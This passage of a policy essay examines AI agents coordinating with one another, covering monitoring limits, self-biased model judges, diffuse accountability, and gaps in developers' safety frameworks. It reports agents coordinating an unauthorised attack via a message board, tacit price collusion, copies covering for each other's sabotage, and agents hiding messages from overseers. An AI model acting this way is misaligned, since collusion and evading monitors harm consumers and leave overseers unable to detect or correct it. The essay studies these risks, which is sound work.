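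Agents from a single developer can still coordinate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on another company through a message board that nobody had authorised. But OpenAI could respond to what its own agents had done. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. No developer can run the same checks on a competitor's agents.

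The comparison with a vendor has three limits. First, a developer loses control of a model once customers can download it and run it themselves. Keppo and colleagues used such a model for most of their pricing experiments, and no later change by its developer would affect their copy.

Price coordination may also be invisible in any one account. A monitor that reads one hotel's conversations sees an agent that declines to cut its rates, which is ordinary. It has to compare the hotel with its competitors to detect that none of them ever cuts rates. RealPage knew which buildings competed in a city, but the developer of a general-purpose agent may not know that two of its customers are rivals. To find out, it would have to combine their private records, which would create the kind of data pool that worried the Justice Department. The developer could keep the comparison away from the pricing agents,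 but customers would have to trust it to do so.

The monitor may itself be a language model. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own developer or family. A developer that monitors its agents with its own model may therefore miss errors that an outsider would catch, even though the developer sees more than the outsider does.

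When agents come from different developers, each developer sees only its own side. A marketplace or a regulator could observe all the prices, but not the instructions and reasoning behind them. If competing developers exchanged their customers' records to get that information, the exchange might itself create an antitrust problem.

### Who answers for the result

The Justice Department could sue RealPage and its landlords because it knew who had supplied the software, who had used it and what contracts connected them. Responsibility is harder to assign with a general-purpose model, because the developer trained the model, another company may have built the agent, and the customer wrote the instructions. In Jain and Kiran's test, the customer's wording changed how quickly the firms divided the market, which is a reason to hold customers responsible for their prompts. But a customer who asks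 for efficiency has not asked for collusion and can't see what the rival's agent will do.

Hammond and colleagues list "accountability diffusion" among the ethical problems of systems with many agents, and call for work on who is liable for harm that no single AI system causes. For example, each of the 20 firms that reject the same applicant can defend its own ranking, and none of them decided that the applicant should get no interviews. If all 20 used one developer's model, the applicant could at least point to a company that is able to change the result, whether or not the law would require it to. If the firms used models from five developers, the applicant could not point to any one company that is able to do so.

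### What the developers' safety frameworks cover

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that explain which dangers they test for before releasing a model and how they will respond. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not list coordination between agents as a risk category, whether the agents come from one developer or several.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that automates research, and the last concerns AI in high-stakes settings that could carry out sabotage. A group of agents that cooperated in such sabotage could fall under the last threshold, because it refers to "AI systems" in the plural, but it requires a much higher chance of global catastrophe. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research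 on societal impacts.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) covers four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment. One warning level applies when a model is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that the company cannot rule out it undermining human control. Agents that hid messages from an overseer might show the same abilities, but the definition refers to a single model. Google DeepMind says it is still considering whether other kinds of risk belong in the framework.

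OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also lists less understood risks, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance on tests and evasion of safeguards as examples. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These lists may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the Preparedness Framework was under revision.

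The omission partly reflects how developers build such frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and finds that they all use capability thresholds, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without new protections. Thresholds suit dangers that come from what one model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon. Collusion also depends on how many agents are in a market, what instructions their owners give them and which other agents they interact with. A model could pass a test alone and still help keep prices high when four copies of it sell in the same market.

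### Should the frameworks include it?

One reason to include coordination in the frameworks is that a developer can test many copies of a new model together before release, which no customer or competition authority can do. Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for testing their systems in isolation even though the systems will interact in use. Testing several copies together would not be expensive, since academic researchers have already run hundreds of small simulated markets. Coordination can also defeat the frameworks' protections against other dangers, if a model that should report sabotage covers for a copy of itself.

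The case for leaving price coordination to competition law is strong where the only harm is a high price. AI developers' risk frameworks exist for catastrophes, and the $25 a month that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate is added to an apartment's rent is not a catastrophe. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Price coordination is plausible, and researchers can measure it in a simulated market, but prices can come down again. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the worst risks instead of covering every obligation it has. A competition authority can also demand records from all the firms in a market and all their suppliers, which matters most when the agents come from different providers.

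However, competition law mostly requires an agreement, so tacit collusion may go unaddressed if it is left to that law. The law also barely covers a reviewing agent that approves mistakes made by another copy of itself inside one company. Jain and Kiran propose that firms test their pricing agents in simulations with differently worded prompts and disclose the prompts they use. This would partly address tacit collusion in markets, but a firm can't run the test properly without knowing what its rivals' agents are like.

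Responsibility is better divided by type of harm. Developers should name coordination that defeats oversight as a risk in their frameworks, because only they can test for it early and the consequences could be severe. OpenAI has already run this kind of test by trying to get isolated models to contact each other. High prices should be left to competition authorities and developers' ordinary usage rules. Developers could still help the authorities know where to look by publishing how copies of each new model behave in a standard simulated market, with each other and with competitors' models.
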